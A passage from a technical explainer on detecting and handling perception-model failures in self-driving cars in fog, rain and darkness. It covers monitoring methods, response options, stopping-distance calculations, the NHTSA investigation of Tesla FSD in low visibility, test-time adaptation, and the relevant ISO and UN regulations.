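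The percentages in the table are limits that the theory guarantees, not measured rates. Zhang and colleagues measured false alarms for a language model answering questions, and the rate stayed below its 15% target throughout. Neither group tested real fog, rain or darkness. Noise affects every part of an image in much the same way, whereas fog hides distant objects most, so a detection delay measured with noise may not predict the delay in fog.

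### No labels, a few labels or a second sensor

A label-free estimate is available immediately and takes little compute, so a team can run one on every vehicle. It makes most sense in conditions where the team has already compared the estimate with true accuracy. If ATC was within three percentage points of true accuracy on labelled drives in light rain, it is reasonable to use it for light rain on similar roads, but that result is only weak evidence that it will be accurate in the first heavy snow.

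A few audited labels are the better default for deciding whether a model is still good enough. The team needs to choose images at random within each condition, because auditing only suspicious-looking frames would exaggerate the error and miss confident mistakes. Each label also needs to be quick to make. The best monitor in the CIFAR-10 test used about 760 true labels before raising its alarm. At the 3.3 hours ACDC needed to segment each image, that many labels would take about 2,500 hours. Marking whether the model missed a pedestrian takes far less time. Labels that arrive two days late are still useful for tracking seasonal changes, but not for responding to a fog bank.

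Another sensor can check the camera model within the same second. Suppose LiDAR detects 80 pedestrians and the camera model finds 68 of them. If the two miss people independently, the camera model finds about 85% of all pedestrians. But fog scatters laser light too, so both may miss the same people. If there were 100 pedestrians and the camera model found only five of the 20 that LiDAR missed, it would have found 73% of them.

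The team can correct for this by using the LiDAR detections as the synthetic labels in Zhang and colleagues' method. An annotator would then audit a small random sample of the camera images, including scenes where LiDAR detected nobody. The correction works only if the annotator can see the people both sensors missed, so auditing the darkest frames may require a thermal camera or a staged test with pedestrians in known positions.

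## Acting on an alarm

A car that drives into fog has a few seconds to respond, but the team that trained its model can take weeks. One alarm may therefore require both an immediate response that protects the car and a slower one that prepares the model for the next fog.

| Response | When it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | The model has passed its acceptance test in these conditions | The test may not cover this severity |
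| Slow down | The view has worsened, or the cause is still unclear | Needless braking in front of other traffic |
| Rely on another sensor | That sensor still works and detects the same objects | Both sensors may fail together |
| Adapt | The images still show the objects, and the conditions will last | The update may make the model worse |
| Restore the source model | The adapted model has collapsed, or earlier conditions have returned | The source model may also be poor here |
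| Hand over or stop | The system can no longer drive safely | The driver may not be ready, or the car may stop in a live lane |
| Collect labels and retrain | The conditions will return | It does nothing for the current drive |

Slowing down is usually the best immediate response because it helps regardless of what caused the alarm, and the car can speed up again if the alarm was false. Restoring the source model undoes a bad update, but OnDA's rain experiment showed that it can also discard learning that would help in the next storm.

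A car with a second sensor needs a rule for which one to trust when they disagree. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argued in 2025 that disagreements between cameras and radar or LiDAR reduce safety, and that Tesla had turned off its cars' radars for this reason. A car that brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle will indeed brake for the false alarms of both. But a team can test in advance which sensor is more reliable in fog and give it more weight in those conditions. Yeniçağ's *Elon Musk'tan otonom sürüş itirafı* reports that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, equips its vehicles with 13 cameras, four LiDARs and six radars. It also reports Musk's admission that Tesla's cameras have difficulty detecting small, dark animals on grey tarmac at night.

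### What adaptation cannot recover

Suppose two foggy scenes differ only in that one contains a pedestrian, and the camera records identical images of them. A model given only this image produces the same answer for both scenes, whatever its weights, so it must be wrong about one of them. Adaptation can change which scene it gets wrong, but cannot make it right about both.

Fog usually removes information gradually. In the earlier example, fog with b = 0.02 left a difference of 18 grey levels between a coat and a wall 50 m away. At 150 m it would leave 2.5, and beyond about 196 m less than one, the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image can record. (Averaging many noisy pixels can reveal a smaller difference, but a distant pedestrian covers few pixels.)

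A model that misses the coat at 50 m isn't using information in the image, so adaptation may help. At 200 m, the image lacks that information, and the car needs a different measurement. It can get one from another sensor, or from the same camera at closer range if it is travelling slowly enough to stop when the pedestrian appears.

### The time budget

At 30 m/s (108 km/h), a car covers 45 m during a reaction time of 1.5 seconds. Braking at 6 m/s² then takes 30²/(2 × 6) = 75 m, so the car needs 120 m to stop. If the monitor needs a 10-second window, the car travels another 300 m before anyone starts to react.

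Suppose a lorry has broken down 200 m inside a fog bank, and the model will not detect it in time. At 30 m/s, the car has to begin its response within 80 m of entering the fog, which gives the monitor 2.7 seconds. At 20 m/s, the car needs only 63 m to stop, which gives the monitor 6.8 seconds. Slowing by a third on a weak early warning therefore more than doubles the time available to confirm it.

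Wet or snowy roads leave the monitor even less time. If the tyres allow braking at only 3 m/s², stopping from 30 m/s takes 195 m, and the monitor has less than 0.2 seconds. The car would have to slow before it reached the fog, relying on a forecast, a roadside sensor or a warning from a vehicle ahead.

In fog, a car's safe speed depends on how far away the model can reliably detect an obstacle. If that distance is 60 m, setting the stopping distance, 1.5v + v²/12, equal to 60 gives a speed of about 19 m/s, or 70 km/h. A team can measure the detection distance at several fog densities before release and store the matching speed limits in the vehicle.

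The calculation assumes an alert driver. Each extra second that a distracted driver takes to respond adds 30 m at motorway speed.

### The Tesla investigation

The best-documented field case of late warnings concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that a human must supervise. On 17 October 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened a preliminary evaluation of FSD in poor visibility in response to four crash reports. On 18 March 2026, it upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that often precedes a recall.

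By then NHTSA had identified nine incidents, all of them crashes. In one, the car killed a pedestrian, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the first stage, describes how Tesla began replacing a combination of cameras and radar with cameras alone in mid-2021. Tesla also added software to detect when the cameras could no longer see well enough.

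In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's FSD software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras' view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla began developing an update to the detection software on 28 June 2024, the day after it submitted its report on the fatal crash of November 2023. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine incidents if the cars had had it. This does not mean it would have prevented those three crashes, and it would probably not have changed the other six incidents.

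NHTSA believes crashes may have been under-reported, because Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying and analysing them uniformly. The nine known crashes therefore cannot show how often FSD fails in fog or glare, or whether it fails more often than a human driver.

NHTSA opened the engineering analysis, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, in a second document with the same date and title. There, NHTSA extends its concern from the original detection software to the updated version, and plans to analyse six more recent incidents. At that point it did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it.

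Tesla has made more confident claims in public. On an April 2025 earnings call, it claimed that counting photons directly had eliminated the loss of camera performance in glare. Reading the sensor more directly could preserve detail that later image processing discards, but it could not restore detail in a saturated pixel or remove fog between the camera and a pedestrian. Musk also replied to a post about FSD's difficulties in fog, rain and direct sunlight by writing that it "can operate in all conditions".

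Some of the evidence behind Tesla's position is confidential. Tesla requested confidentiality for an entire response to NHTSA, so no public version of it exists (NHTSA, *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025*, 2025).

On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). In several of them, NHTSA asks how long FSD takes to recognise an obscured view after it first appears, how long FSD then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert FSD switches off. NHTSA also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A less noticeable alert can slow the driver's reaction even if FSD detects the problem just as quickly.

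NHTSA also asks what Tesla changed to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and how those changes affected the rate of missed detections. All answers were originally due on 12 August, but NHTSA (2026) extended the deadline for this one to 23 September.

The alleged defect is a failure to detect degraded visibility and warn the driver appropriately. NHTSA has not established that this defect exists or that domain adaptation failed. The agency's definition of reduced visibility covers conditions that the vehicle cannot clear, such as airborne dust. The agency notes that wipers may clear ordinary rain and headlights may deal with darkness. Adapting the model would help little with many of the remaining conditions.

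News coverage up to late November 2026 reports neither a recall nor a decision to close the investigation. On 13 October a Tesla struck a parked patrol car in California, and its driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD on. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) cautions that investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active or that poor visibility played a part. On 21 November Tesla announced the first release of FSD version 15. According to the release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), it has a new vision encoder, improves the rate of critical interventions 25-fold and handles speed better in bad weather. It also monitors the driver's attention less strictly in the faster driving modes, which could make a late alert more dangerous.

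### Deciding whether to adapt

If the vehicle is safe and the new conditions are likely to last, adapting the model is an option. Adapting makes little sense in a 1 km tunnel, because a car at 30 m/s leaves it after 33 seconds.

*To Adapt or Not to Adapt?* (Colomer, Dovesi and colleagues, 2023) introduced Hamlet, which saves computation by training mainly when conditions change. When a detector finds a shift in the incoming images, Hamlet starts adapting, then reduces training once conditions settle. It also limits the computation in each update by choosing how much of the network to run the backward pass through. Hamlet could segment and adapt at more than 29 frames per second on one consumer graphics card, which addresses the speed problem that its predecessor, OnDA, had not solved.

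Knowing that conditions have changed does not show that adaptation will help. Wang and colleagues therefore examine what an update did to the predictions. Their study of prediction fragmentation, described earlier as a label-free sign of harm, also turns this sign into a decision for each image:

1. Run the source model, make one update, and run the model again.
2. Measure how the two sets of predictions differ. For driving images, the measure is the share of pixels whose class changed.
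3. Compare this share with two cut-points set in advance on labelled images. A large change restores the source model. A smaller change allows more updates, up to a limit, and adaptation stops early if the changes become too fragmented.

They tested this on ACDC with a small SegFormer and an aggressive version of Tent that made eight updates per image. At night, the source model scored 19.4 mIoU and the adapted model 18.2. Adaptation worsened segmentation on 57.5% of the night images. With the decision rule, that share fell to 25.5% and mIoU rose to 19.3, 0.1 points below the source model. In fog, rain and snow, the model adapted with the rule scored 0.7 to 1.0 points above the source model.

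The average score again rose while some regions got worse. In rain, mIoU rose from 37.8 after one update to 38.7 after eight, but the share of the changed area in regions that adaptation made worse also rose, from 26% to 45%.

It is less clear that the rule picks the right images. When Wang and colleagues restored the source model for the same share of images chosen at random, the results were about as good overall, except in fog. Most of the benefit on driving images therefore came from adapting less. The rule also needs labelled images to set its cut-points, and the tests used separate cut-points for each condition, so a vehicle would have to detect whether it was in rain or snow.

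The measure worked better on heart scans. The rule restored the source model for 130 of 230 scans, which cut the share of scans made worse from 58.7% to 20.0% and hardly changed average accuracy. It also did better than choosing the same number of scans at random. Wang and colleagues caution that they had seen this dataset's evaluation results while designing the rule. When they froze the design and tested it on a new set of prostate scans, the harmful share of the changed area fell by 39%, compared with 90% on the heart scans.

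For a street model, a simpler policy seems safer for now. The team would adapt the model only in conditions where labelled tests have shown a gain, and use the source model everywhere else. Based on these results, a team following this policy would not adapt this SegFormer at night.

### Leaving the permitted conditions

An operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions in which an automated system is meant to work. ISO 34503 (2023) provides a common structure for describing an ODD, covering road layout, surrounding traffic, and environmental conditions such as rain, fog and light. A developer can use it to replace "good weather" with measurable limits, such as a minimum visibility. The standard does not cover how the vehicle should respond when it reaches those limits, which is left to other rules.

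ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is not good enough for the situation. A typical example is low sun that hides a pedestrian from an undamaged camera. Developers who follow the standard must identify such triggering conditions, evaluate the risk and reduce it, for example by improving the sensors or restricting where the system may operate. They must also keep looking for unknown hazards after release. The standard does not set a universal detection time, so the developer has to justify one with a calculation like the one above.

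UN Regulation 157 (2020), which covers automated lane keeping, requires manufacturers to have ways of detecting and compensating for weather that shortens the sensors' range. Its examples include slowing down, returning control to the driver and preventing the system from switching on. Bad weather also counts as an unplanned event that can require the system to ask the driver to take over.

If the driver does not respond to a takeover request, the system normally has to wait at least 10 seconds before it begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre, usually a controlled stop. At 30 m/s, the car travels 300 m in that time. Stopping at 4 m/s², the usual limit for this manoeuvre, takes another 113 m. The perception model may therefore have to work for more than 400 m in the conditions that triggered the request. The alarm has to come while the model still has some margin, because a handover is a poor plan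 if the model fails as soon as it leaves its ODD.

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle-standards forum extended its rules to vehicles that need no driver, adopting what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. Manufacturers must present a safety case, a documented argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk, and operate a safety management system, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The new UN Regulation No. 185 also contains requirements for fallback, the response when the system can no longer drive normally. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists amendments to the fallback requirements among the final changes.

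These rules would not settle the Tesla case because they cover systems that perform the entire driving task. FSD (Supervised) leaves the driver responsible, so the timing of its alerts matters a great deal.

### Approving a model that changes itself

Regulators usually approve a system in a known configuration. Under UN Regulation 156 (2020), manufacturers must track software versions, assess whether an update affects an approved function, and get further approval if it does. This process suits a model that the team adapts offline and releases as a numbered version.

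Test-time adaptation is hard to reconcile with vehicle testing, because two cars that left the factory with identical software may soon have different weights. The new UN rules add to the difficulty. A companion global technical regulation, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises as a proposal, combines simulation, track and road tests with monitoring and reporting after deployment. Test results for one set of weights are weak evidence of how the car will perform with weights it produces later.

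A manufacturer could try to make the adaptation procedure part of the approved system. It would need to specify which parameters may change and by how much, then show that the vehicle remains safe throughout that range. This might be feasible for a few normalisation averages with tight limits. It is much harder for CoTTA, which can change every weight, because no test could cover more than a tiny fraction of the possible models.

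The vehicle would also need to record which model version was active at each moment. Without the exact weights, an investigator could replay the camera images from a crash and get different predictions from those the car acted on.

It is more practical to seek approval for a set of frozen models, such as the separate day and night models suggested earlier, and the rule that switches between them. An adapting copy can run in the background without controlling the car. When the copy appears to do better than the frozen models, the vehicle sends its weights and selected images to the team, which labels a sample of the images and decides whether to test a new release.
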